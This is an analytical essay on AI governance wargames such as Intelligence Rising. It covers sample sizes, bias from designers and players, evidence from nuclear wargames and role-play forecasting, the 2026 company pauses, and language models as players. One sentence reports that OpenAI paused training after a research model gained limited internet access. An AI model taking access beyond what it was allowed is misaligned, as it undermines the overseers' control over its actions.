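RAND played its Robot Insurgency scenario four times, so an outcome that never occurred in those runs could still be more likely than not. The games with a cautious United States and a cautious China had one run each, so they rule out almost no outcomes.

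In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. If every game offered that choice and the games were independent, the chance of a delay could still be as high as about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That is low enough to show that delay was rare in this game. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent would take 299 games without a delay, or about 1,400 hours of play at the average length of the original 43.

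Real runs are not independent, so the true limits are higher. The same three people facilitated all 43 games and regularly exchanged lessons, and many players came by word of mouth from circles interested in AI risk. If one facilitator tends to describe a delay as hopeless, fewer teams will choose it in all of that facilitator's games. Survey researchers have a rough correction for such clusters. Suppose that each facilitator ran about 14 games, and that the results of games with the same facilitator have a correlation of 0.1. The 43 games then carry about as much information as

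43 ÷ (1 + 13.3 × 0.1) ≈ 18

independent ones, and the limit rises from 7 to about 15 per cent. The correlation is invented, and nobody has published the data needed to estimate the real one.

However many games are run, the calculation limits the probability of an outcome only under those rules and with that kind of player. The structured version of Intelligence Rising has no team for the European Union, so no European player can broker a treaty between Washington and Beijing. After a thousand games without European mediation, the formula would put its chance at no more than 0.3 per cent per game. The games would provide no evidence about whether the real chance was 1 per cent or 40 per cent.

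The number of possible combinations is a further difficulty. Suppose that a researcher describes governance with five two-valued variables:

- American domestic control is weak or strong.
- Chinese domestic control is weak or strong.
- Relations between the two countries are hostile or cooperative.
- Inspectors can or cannot verify an agreement.
- The final decision on deployment belongs to a company or a government.

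These already make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If the researcher classifies each of 43 games by the combination at its end, there are only about 1.3 games for each. Even if every combination were equally likely, chance alone would leave about eight of them empty:

32 × (31/32)⁴³ ≈ 8

Players favour some combinations over others, so more would be empty than if every combination were equally likely. The researcher could not tell which were empty by chance and which the players had avoided.

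A set of 32 is too large for most written scenario exercises as well. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), which reviews ways to map routes to human-level AI, puts the usual number at two to eight scenarios. One technique, scenario network mapping, typically handles 30 to 50. Its users connect the scenarios with arrows and often care more about the connections than about the individual stories. All 32 combinations would fit on such a map. A researcher could draw each game as a route from one combination to the next, and an author could then write about the combinations that no group of players had reached.

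## How much of the outcome comes from the designers and the players?

Some combinations of governance may be missing from the 43 games because the rules made them hard to reach, or because the players would never have tried them. Game designers preset part of the governance through the dice rules, the list of teams and the length of a turn. Readers of the results rarely look at these choices, which are less visible than the axis labels that preset governance in a grid.

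### Patterns that the rules help to produce

The influence of designers and players is easier to check in Intelligence Rising than in most games because Gruetzemacher and colleagues name the rule or component connected with nearly every recurring pattern. The table uses their list, but the last column is an interpretation.

| Pattern in the games | Connected rule or component | What the players could still decide | Main source of the pattern |
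|---|---|---|---|
| Companies outrun governments | New AI products create harms, and each team has two policy actions per turn | Which harms to deal with, and when | Rules |
| Nationalisation is easier in China | Only the US government faces extra checks | Whether to attempt it | Rules |
| American elections disrupt long-term plans | A die roll every two turns | How the new president behaves | Rules for the timing, players for the size of the disruption |
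| Parties break treaties | The facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply | Whether to cheat | Both |
| The bloc in second place attacks the leader | Victory conditions and scores for military and cyber power | Whether to attack | Players, under pressure from the rules |
| The Chinese government and its company act as one | They are separate teams | Almost everything | Players |
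| The Chinese government puts safety first | None listed | Almost everything | Players |

The first pattern follows almost directly from the rules. A company's research capacity can grow every turn, but a government always has two policy actions each turn. Suppose AI products create one new harm in the first turn, two in the second, three in the third and four in the fourth, and each harm takes one action to fix. A government that fixed as many harms as it could each turn would still have three left at the end, and it would have had only one action to spare for treaties, elections or safety.

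The designers intended governments in the game to be slow. They point out that regulators took about a century to bring deaths from cars under control and left social media alone for more than a decade. Those are good reasons for the rule, but they also mean that slow governments in the game are not new evidence that real governments will be slow. The games do add one new observation, which is that players fell behind in most games even though the cycle of new products and new harms repeated several times, giving them a chance to see it coming.

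A pattern built into the simulation can also affect later conclusions. The facilitators think China often did well at building safe AI because it could nationalise its companies so easily. China would probably have lost some of that advantage if the designers had made Beijing roll against resistance inside the Communist Party, or against engineers leaving for other countries.

The designers chose how often an election could change who held power. If each election had an even chance of replacing the president, a game with two elections would have a 75 per cent chance of at least one change (1 − 0.5²). The effects of a change were stronger in some games than in others, depending on how the players portrayed the new president. The facilitators take this variation as a sign of real uncertainty.

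The merging of the Chinese teams is the pattern most likely to have come from the players. In the four-team version, each country has one government and one company, yet only the Chinese pair usually planned everything together. The rules may still have contributed a little, because Tencent's players had less reason to resist if they knew the state could take over their company at any time.

### Who gets a team

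Having one company per country also affects great-power relations, because any race between the companies is a race between the United States and China. With a second Chinese developer, the Chinese government would have a domestic rivalry to manage, as the US government does in games with two American companies.

Start-ups, most states and the public have no team. The designers left them out because, in the early free-form games, actors who could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern it rarely affected the outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that extra actors might make only a marginal difference because power over AI is so concentrated, but they would like to see a full-scale wargame with many more actors.

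This reasoning is partly circular. In a free-form game, the facilitator decides what a union's strike or a health ministry's ban achieves. A facilitator who thinks unions are weak will rule that the strike fails, and the designers will then have a reason to leave unions out of the next version.

The designers acknowledge that their reasons for leaving out start-ups have weakened over time. Small companies produced much of the most innovative AI, but they appear in the game only as outside shocks. The designers made Microsoft a team mainly because it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last. They also found it hard to represent companies such as Meta and the French developer Mistral, which let anyone download their models. As a result, domestic control is easier in the game than it would be in reality. A US government that takes over Alphabet in the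 game controls most of the country's AI, but a real one would still have to deal with every start-up and every copy of a downloadable model.

The simulation represents the public only through the soft-power score and the election odds. Voters can therefore vote a president out, but they can't organise, bargain or change their demands.

A wargame held in Warsaw in September 2025 included a wider range of roles from across society. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings as AI advances, adapted the *AI 2027* exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement. Over four rounds and three hours, they played governments, AI laboratories, meat companies, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media. The scenario began in January 2029, with China introducing an AI system for farming caged chickens at home and in parts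 of Africa.

The extra actors changed how governments and companies behaved. Advocates organised a strike by vegan employees of a major AI company over the use of its technology in farming, and the strike worked for a while. Then American laboratories developed AGI, which made the strikers replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them. Meat companies lobbied the government into revoking or freezing the tax-exempt status of several organisations. One frustrated donor tried to assassinate the US president.

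None of this changed the ending. The United States and China agreed to a pause in AI development that soon collapsed, and by the last turn they were close to a world war. An earlier run with an animal-welfare scenario had ended the same way. This gives the designers of Intelligence Rising limited support, because the Warsaw game took its basic structure from an exercise about a US–China race. The organisers said that next time they would require more of the players' actions to concern animals.

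The designers' argument is therefore more convincing about who wins the race than about how a state treats its companies and citizens along the way. The strike briefly gave a developer's staff control of the company, and the state took control of the company's hiring through the dismissals. Any account of domestic control should include both events, regardless of what happened in the last turn.

AI companies seem to take the public seriously as an actor. In October 2026, Curi reported for Axios that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately gaming out a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe (*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios in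 preparedness exercises, and said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the November midterm elections and then move quickly to shut AI down. They also expected obstacles: a Congress that doesn't understand the technology, an economy that depends on building AI infrastructure, and dangerous models that people have already downloaded. Curi says the preparation is mainly educating members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster.

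Curi describes no roles, rules or results, so these exercises may be closer to written planning than to a game with opposing players. They still suggest a path that Intelligence Rising can hardly produce, in which voters angered by a disaster could force strong domestic control on a president and companies that both opposed it. In the game, the same disaster would lower the stability score and perhaps the president's chances of re-election, but the teams would still decide everything else.

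### Who played, and who was in charge

Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, six across Belgium, Sweden and France, one in Singapore, and none in China. The other eight were fully remote.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the groups that played included seven university courses, seven think tanks or other non-governmental organisations, six student groups, six training courses outside universities, four AI companies, three academic groups, two insurance companies and three others. Their list has no category for governments.

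The remaining five of the 43 games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people work on AI risk. Each of these five had between 20 and 60 players, while the other games usually had 8 to 12. On those figures, between about a fifth and a half of all players took part at one of these conferences.

Specialists were common elsewhere too. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or AI governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. At least 39 games had some players from either group. The designers think having these players made the actions more realistic. It also means many players were already worried about advanced AI when they arrived, which may be why almost every game had a team that championed safety.

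Nearly every game had a safety champion, but because of this bias, that is weak evidence that a real company or government would take that role. No team delayed radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, and this finding is stronger because players this aware of the danger should have been more willing to delay than most people. However, players who have read a lot about AI races may act one out because they expect the scenario to go that way.

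Professional background also influenced play. Players with technical training focused on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to institutions and markets. A group of engineers could therefore end a game with weak governance only because none of them was interested in governance.

The portrayal of China is a bigger problem. Most players came from Europe and the United States, and many felt much more comfortable acting for Western governments and companies than for Chinese ones. The facilitators doubt that confidence makes a portrayal accurate. They noticed that even Americans had trouble switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

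These weaknesses affect the patterns that came from the players rather than the rules. In these games, the Chinese government that puts safety first and the Chinese company that obeys it mostly reflect Western ideas of China. Those ideas could be correct, but repeating the game with similar players would only confirm that many Westerners share them. The damage done by a new Republican president also depended on players who had spent the previous turns acting for a Democrat.

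The facilitators had even more influence than the players because they ruled on every unusual action. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher helped design the game, ran it, remembered what happened and wrote the study. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to.

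### A fast game with a lesson

Intelligence Rising is meant both to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as primarily a teaching tool. The two purposes can conflict, because a teaching game succeeds if players learn the intended lesson, but a game is only useful for research if its outcomes can contradict what its designers believe.

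The designers' influence is clearest in the pace of technology. In 2019 they made AI advance faster than their own median estimates so that players would leave thinking progress might be quicker than they had expected. A short timeline also kept world politics familiar to the end of the game. Real progress turned out to be closer to the sped-up version than to the designers' estimates.

The designers were right about the speed, but their choice still affects governance. If radically transformative AI becomes possible after five turns, a government has ten policy actions before then. If the same research took ten turns, the government would have 20 actions, and there would be five elections instead of two. Regulators would have more time to act, but presidents would also have more chances to undo their work. Nobody can tell from games played at one speed which effect is larger.

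### What experiments say about players and formats

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues value wargames for their ecological validity, meaning that the conditions of play resemble those of real decisions. In experimental wargames, researchers give up some of that resemblance to identify causes. They vary one or two conditions at random, keep the rest the same and play many times. Two large series of wargames about nuclear weapons also provide evidence on whether it matters who plays.

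In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) divided 580 players into 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly assigned each team a way to hack and disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, a matching weakness in its own, both, or neither. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, and no opponent or facilitator responded to it, so every team faced the same two scenarios.

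No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21 per cent of the teams with only the hacking tool used them, as did 11 per cent of those with both the tool and the weakness. Every team that used nuclear weapons had started with the tool, but only nine of 97 teams used them.

The players' expertise made less difference. In the second scenario, 81 per cent of the teams with a nuclear expert put their forces on alert, compared with 82 per cent of the others. Six of the 48 teams with an expert used nuclear weapons, as did three of the 49 without one. That gap is too small to mean much, and it is no evidence that experts are more cautious.

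Schneider and colleagues ran the game in Thailand, Norway, Argentina and the United States, and about 29 per cent of the players were not American. But the researchers designed it to test the effects of hacking, and left the influence of culture and different kinds of expertise to later research. A group in Argentina may differ from one at Stanford in age, profession and many other ways besides nationality.

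The players also brought in beliefs the designers had not given them. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without the hacking tool included it in their plans anyway, and many of them relied on it. Someone playing China in an AI game might similarly assume that Beijing has spies in every American laboratory. If the facilitator accepts the assumption, it becomes true in that game.

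Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used an online game called SIGNAL, in which three players, two of them with nuclear weapons, compete for points on a map of invented countries. The data cover 425 games and 1,275 players, some from a university laboratory and some from an online labour market. The nuclear powers had only high-yield weapons in 209 games and also had smaller or specialised ones in the other 216.

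Adding players with a degree, a job in national security or knowledge of nuclear issues had no statistically significant effect on whether a game included nuclear use. Some differences did appear in more detailed tests:

- Women had about 28 per cent lower odds than other players of using nuclear weapons first.
- Players who reported knowledge of nuclear issues had about 26 per cent lower odds of first use, though the evidence for this was weaker.
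- Each extra player with a background in national security raised the odds that a game included high-yield nuclear use by about 40 per cent.

The five fullest statistical models each test six personal characteristics. Of those 30 comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance, so a few isolated effects are not a strong reason to prefer one kind of player.

The format mattered more. Reddie and Goldblum also put similar situations to people in a survey, where having the smaller and specialised weapons made escalation significantly more likely. In the game, these weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by only 2 per cent, which could easily be chance. Players knew which round was the last, and that nobody could retaliate after it. When the researchers excluded that round, the estimate rose to 24 per cent, though it was still not significant.

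Intelligence Rising has a similar weakness. Its players know roughly when the session will end, and many of the attacks and all of the final safety rolls happen in the last turn. A company that waits two more years for safety research may have no turns left to benefit from it. Some of the players' refusal to delay could therefore come from knowing that the session will soon end.

The difference between the two nuclear series is larger than any effect of expertise within them. Reddie and Goldblum's coefficients imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of the SIGNAL games that had only high-yield weapons. In Schneider and colleagues' second scenario, 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a share of games played by two nuclear powers over several rounds and the second is a share of single decisions by a team.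 But a contest for points on a screen is plainly a different experience from a cabinet discussion about an invasion, as RAND's two Cold War games had already suggested.

Playing in person may matter too. In Schneider and colleagues' games, 56 per cent of teams that met online put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario, compared with 86 per cent of teams that met in person. Teams weren't randomly assigned to a format, so differences between the players may explain the gap. Intelligence Rising's facilitators found people more engaged and creative in person but saw no direct effect on the stories, and their study doesn't separate online games from in-person ones.

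These experiments suggest that, in AI governance games, replacing students with officials might change the results less than changing the rules or the starting conditions. It is less clear that the players' beliefs have a small effect, because neither series measured how dangerous people think advanced AI is, the belief that divided American players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises. Neither series included games in China.

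### Remedies, tried and untried

Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose several remedies, and the experimental studies suggest another. The people who run these games have already tried some of them.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| More, and more varied, facilitators | Three similar people made most of the rulings | Partly. The charity that runs the game had at least eight by April 2024, but the study covers only the original three |
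| AI role-plays by other teams | The designers test their own ideas | Yes, by RAND, the AI Futures Project and Sentient Futures, though their rules differ too much for a direct comparison |
| Players from other parts of the world | Westerners imagine China | Hardly. RAND's exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France added Europeans |
| Narrower games about one risk | A broad game treats each subject thinly | Yes, in RAND's crisis exercises and in Warsaw |
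| A full-scale wargame with many actors | The cast is small | Not in the 43 games. Such a wargame can take a year to plan and several days to play |
| Surveys and interviews with players | Facilitators judge the game's effects by impression | Under way when the study appeared |
| Random assignment of conditions | Rules, players and chance are hard to separate | Yes, in the nuclear experiments, but not in the 43 games |

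The second remedy would work better if the teams shared their records. The Hoover Institution plans an open archive of wargames, which would let outsiders check whether a pattern also appears in games by other designers. For example, the finding that players secretly defect from treaties would be more convincing if it also appeared in games whose facilitator never asked the players whether they wanted to cheat.

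Large wargames often use a *white cell*, one or more people whose only job is to rule on the players' actions. A full white cell may take too many people for an afternoon's game, but two facilitators could each write down the odds that an action succeeds before either speaks. Ten of the 43 games already had two or three facilitators, so they would have needed no extra people. Large gaps between the facilitators' numbers would show which results depended on who was in charge.

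The designers may already have the material for another test. Since 2023, some groups have played with the policy tree, but the study excluded their games. In the 43 games without it, government players struggled to think of useful policies and usually reacted too late. If players with the policy tree react just as late, a lack of ideas can't be the main reason, and the limit of two actions per turn becomes a more likely explanation. If they react earlier, part of the governments' apparent slowness came from the players' inexperience.

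## Do role-plays predict what real decision-makers do?

Better rules and more varied players would make an AI game easier to interpret, but they wouldn't show that the players decide as real leaders would. Since the AI race hasn't finished, researchers can test this on past disputes instead. They can give players the facts as they stood before the decision, disguise the names, and compare what the players decide with what really happened.

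### Students, game theorists and eight disputes

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) compared three ways of predicting the outcome of six real conflicts. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, an argument inside a British steelmaker about new plant, and a protest by artists seeking government financial support.

The players were mostly university students with no special knowledge of the dispute. Each read a description of their role, then a description of the dispute, and met the other players in character. In the nurses' dispute, two managers faced two union negotiators, and if they hadn't agreed after half an hour they had to accept a mediator. Each group played until it reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. The players then picked the closest match from a printed list of possible decisions. Green counted the forecast as correct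 if the real parties had made the same decision.

Other students read about the same disputes and picked from the same lists without role-playing, a method Green calls unaided judgement. Green also emailed the material to game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, and 21 of them sent predictions.

The role-plays were right 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the unaided students 28 per cent. Picking at random would have given 27 per cent. The game theorists beat the students only because of one case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a controversial product. The game theorists were right 84 per cent of the time in that case, and the role-plays 76 per cent. Nobody played the drug's consumers, so the board had nobody to negotiate with. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued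 for leaving this case out because role-play is meant for conflicts in which the parties respond to each other. Without it, the game theorists did no better than chance.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped the drug case and added three conflicts of the types that game theorists had said they could forecast. In one of them, Iraq threatened in 1975 to bomb a Syrian dam on the Euphrates. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight conflicts.

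| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's salary grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
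| Euphrates dam | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Role-plays were more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁸, or 0.4 per cent. The most common role-play answer was right in seven conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. It was wrong for the artists' protest, where only four of the 14 groups predicted that the government would give in.

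Few people expected these results. Before hearing them, 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including business academics and mediators, gave median estimates of 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-play.

Expertise made little difference within the groups either. Game theorists with more than five years' experience made correct predictions less often than those with less experience. In eight of the 17 groups that played the steelmaker's dispute, Green gave the chairman's role to a student who volunteered as a natural leader. Five of those eight groups predicted correctly, as did five of the other nine.

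Scenario authors may not get the same benefit from imagining each side's point of view. Green and Armstrong tested this in *Role Thinking* (2011), using nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they treated as experts, and 103 less experienced students to think through how each party would see the situation and then predict its decision. The naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the others 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time.

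This is the best evidence that a group of players can find something an author working alone would miss. An author who writes down what they think Beijing would do next is doing what those students did, though usually with more time and more knowledge of China. Acting out the roles may help for the reason Schelling gave for using games, which is that nobody can surprise themselves with the other side's reply.

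Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also tested structured analogies, a method in which forecasters look for similar past conflicts and base their predictions on how those ended. Their predictions were right 45 per cent of the time, which was better than guessing. The method needs no players, but it needs good precedents, and a race to build AGI has few.

### Objections to the experiments

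Green acknowledges that eight conflicts is a small sample. Twenty-two groups played the nurses' dispute, which gives a decent estimate for that dispute but no information about others. If the eight were a random sample of all conflicts, a success rate of seven in eight would be compatible with a true rate from about 47 per cent to nearly 100. The 2005 study also reuses five conflicts from the 2002 study, so the two studies can't count as separate confirmations.

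The conflicts weren't a random sample either. Green needed ones with plenty of available information, and concedes that this may have excluded kinds that suit game theory. Armstrong checked whether researchers had picked interesting cases because they were hard to judge, and found no sign of this bias. Compared with unaided judgement, role-play reduced errors by 48 per cent in the three easiest cases and by 50 per cent in the three hardest. This suggests that the difficulty of the cases didn't skew the results, but it doesn't show that results from pay disputes apply to arms races.

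Armstrong was not a neutral judge. Green disclosed in the paper that four of the original six conflicts, and all the role-play results for those four, came from Armstrong's earlier research. Armstrong also expected reviewers to reject the 2002 paper because its findings were unusual, and, with the editor's permission, promised Green to publish it if Green responded reasonably to their substantive concerns. Armstrong disclosed this promise and called for somebody who believes in game theory to repeat the study. Green (2002) made the same request in *Embroiled in a conflict*, a reply to critics, and maintained that their concerns didn't threaten the main conclusion.

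Whether the experiments tested game theory is also debatable. Green found no evidence that the experts had built formal models, so the comparison was with game theorists' judgement. This matters for the reputation of game theory, but much less for anyone choosing between a game and a written scenario.

A student's blog post, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), includes two further responses. Bolton objected that designing a role-play takes knowledge of game theory. Someone does have to decide who the parties are and what they want, but the game theorists received the same role descriptions and did much worse. Wright asked whether people who role-play a conflict and stop just before the end could predict how the real one would finish.

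The fixed lists of answers are the most serious problem with applying these results to AI. Each list had only a few options, and for six of the eight conflicts the researchers compiled it after the conflict was over, so they could make sure it included the right answer. For the two conflicts that Green staged in 2002, the players also saw the options before they began and knew they would have to match their decision to one.

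Green later asked five people to rate each option from 0 to 10 for its usefulness as a forecast. In three conflicts, most of the raters thought no option fully matched what had happened, even though the lists were written with hindsight. The role-play forecasts averaged 6.6 on this scale, compared with 4.3 for the game theorists' forecasts and 4.1 for random choices. Role-play therefore keeps its advantage when partly correct forecasts get credit, but the ratings can't show whether the players would have thought of the right option without a list.

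### The Sigma games

Supporters of role-play also cite a success from the Vietnam War. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool*, which draws on Armstrong's work, describes how senior American officers used role-play to test the strategy of bombing North Vietnam. The role-play suggested that not bombing at all would work better than either limited or full-scale bombing, but the US administration ignored the result.

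The description fits the Sigma games, a series of classified exercises at the Pentagon in the 1960s. In September 1964, Sigma II-64 brought together some of the people who would make the real decisions. The American team included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force. A defence official played the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh.

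The American team mined Haiphong harbour, bombed bridges and airfields, and destroyed every North Vietnamese target on the game's original list, but fighters kept moving into the South. The organisers concluded that bombing would stiffen North Vietnam's will to resist, and that a campaign of slowly increasing bombing would not bring victory. The United States began such a campaign in March 1965, and it failed to stop the North.

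The game predicted that correctly but got much else wrong. By its end, American aircraft were striking targets in China and American troops faced a Chinese division in Laos, neither of which happened in the real war. One of its closest matches with reality came from the opening scenario, which the organisers had fixed before play began. In it, the president sent marines to Vietnam in late February 1965 and ordered a permanent base at Danang. Real marines landed at Danang on 8 March. The United States did bomb North Vietnam, so the claim that not bombing it would have worked better was never tested.

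A remembered success is also weak evidence because nobody retells the failures. The Pentagon ran four or five of these exercises a year. Suppose that each had one main conclusion, with a 10 per cent chance of coming true by luck. After 20 exercises, the chance of at least one lucky success is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

A fair assessment would need the conclusions of all 20 and a record of what analysts who hadn't played predicted at the time. If most of those analysts already doubted the bombing, the game added little.

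Green begins the 2002 paper with a similar story. Executives at a New Zealand electricity company acted out how rival generators would behave in a new market. The result was so far from what they believed that they disregarded it, but one of them later said the exercise had foretold the future. Stories like these are a good reason to test role-play in experiments, but they aren't a substitute for those tests.

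### From one decision to a decade of AI

Green's conflicts had few parties and a single decision that was about to be made. A game of Intelligence Rising covers about ten years, gives players no list of answers to choose from, and lets each decision change the situation for the next one.

Small errors add up quickly over that distance. Suppose that a group of players matches the real decision 62 per cent of the time, as in Green's conflicts, and that a prediction about AI governance depends on five decisions in a row. If the decisions are independent, the group gets all five right with a probability of

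0.62⁵ ≈ 9 per cent

Combining several groups' results greatly improved Green's forecasts, but this only works while every group faces the same question. By the third turn of an AI game, one group may be drafting a treaty while another fights over Taiwan, so their next decisions would have little in common.

In Green's role-plays, the outcome was whatever the group agreed on. In an AI game, a facilitator's ruling or a die roll determines whether a hack succeeds and whether a new system is safe. Even if players imitated Xi Jinping and the head of OpenAI perfectly, the game could still predict the wrong events because someone misjudged how easy it is to steal a model.

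The experiments therefore support using role-play to predict the next move in an existing dispute, such as how China would answer a particular American proposal for inspections. They provide much weaker support for a game's account of the 2030s.

Technology in Intelligence Rising advances at a deliberately fast pace, which proved more accurate than the game's designers expected. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they learned this "to our chagrin", since they had thought of the technology tree as a guide to the coming decades. But the designers, not the players, fixed the pace in advance, so its accuracy is better evidence that experts underestimated AI than that role-play can forecast it.

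The designers also admit that they didn't specifically anticipate ChatGPT or how quickly people adopted it, although the game did include sudden popularity for AI products in general. In 2019 they saw top researchers gathering at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and used the game to explore how talent attracts more talent. The rise of OpenAI and Anthropic has since made it less plausible that one laboratory would attract all the best researchers.

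### The pauses of 2026

Gruetzemacher and colleagues published their patterns in 2024, so later events offer a rough check.

OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

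Both pauses came from companies in the middle of a race, which no one would have expected from the games. Some games did have early pauses, which often helped, but the facilitators suspected that so much caution was unrealistic. The events of 2026 are some evidence that they were too pessimistic.

The real pauses aren't strong evidence, because they were so short. Anthropic's six-week pause would be about 6 per cent of a two-year turn in the game, and OpenAI's 11-day pause about 1.5 per cent, so a facilitator probably wouldn't mention either. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, much as a company that slows down in the game must move its researchers to other work.

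The US government's behavior looks more like the games. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. American governments in the games also usually bargained with companies rather than commanding them. But the real government soon made audits a priority, which players rarely did. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 2027, so it is too early to tell how much control the audits will give the government.

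None of these events tests the most striking result of the 43 games, which is that no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. Those teams had a finished system that could win the game, and often a rival about to finish its own, whereas OpenAI interrupted training and Anthropic postponed it. Holding back a release until the misuse filters improve is closer to the choice in the game, but a commercial model is much less valuable than a system that could settle the contest between two great powers. A company might well pause several times while developing such a system and still refuse to delay deploying it.

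The comparison also leaves too much room for interpretation. The study lists 12 groups of recurring patterns, half of them with several parts, and gives no dates or probabilities. Anthropic's delay resembles the early pauses that helped in some games, but pressing ahead would have resembled the races between companies, so these patterns don't predict which choice Anthropic would make.

### How to score a forecast from a game

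We can only score a forecast if it answers a question with a date and a rule for settling it. The claim that American regulation will be slow has neither. A forecast we could score is whether, on 31 December 2028, a federal law will let an agency stop a company from training an AI model.

The organisers would write the possible answers before play and include "none of these", which deals with the main weakness of Green's lists. Each group would start from the real world on the day it plays. The forecast would be the share of groups that pass such a law, with a small correction because a few runs can't justify certainty. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so if none of ten groups passes the law, the forecast is 1/12, or about 8 per cent.

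The *Brier score* is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

In a real case Armstrong describes, a society of forecasters was negotiating royalties with the publisher of its journal. Unaided judges gave a 12 per cent chance that the talks would end with a cancelled contract, the role-plays implied 42 per cent, and the contract was cancelled. The squared error was (0.12 − 1)² ≈ 0.77 for the judges and (0.42 − 1)² ≈ 0.34 for the role-plays. Role-play was much the better of the two but still did worse than a 50 per cent forecast, which would have scored 0.25, so a single case can't settle whether the method is good.

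A proper test would therefore need dozens of questions, and people who don't play would have to answer them too. Experts could answer from the briefing alone, and a scenario author could answer after writing a story. The facilitator should also record a private forecast before the first run. If the game's predictions are no more accurate than that forecast, the players have added nothing to what the facilitator already believed. Wright's question suggests also comparing each player's forecast before the game with one made just before its end.

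The organisers would have to publish every forecast in advance, including those from games that seemed to go badly, so that nobody could later report only the successes. They could begin with questions that resolve within a year or two. A good record on those would justify some trust in slightly longer forecasts, though a method that predicts next year's law may still fail to predict a treaty ten years away.

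Many claims from the games are also conditional. The claim that a bloc in second place will attack the leader can be scored only if there is a clear leader and the second-place bloc knows it. A forecast of whether a company would delay radically transformative AI is even harder to score, because nobody can check it until a company has such a system ready to deploy, when it is too late to prepare for the company's decision.

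## Can language models play the actors?

Matched games and scored forecasts both need far more runs than most institutes can staff with people. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could play the roles instead. An organiser gives one copy of a model the American president's brief, another the Chinese president's and a third a company head's, and a program passes messages between them. The 299 games that would take human groups about 1,400 hours could run side by side overnight.

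Models also make it easier to change one condition at a time. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that human players bring their own backgrounds and moods, and that even a well-funded programme couldn't run enough games to account for them all. Researchers can start a model afresh for each game and change only one sentence of its brief.

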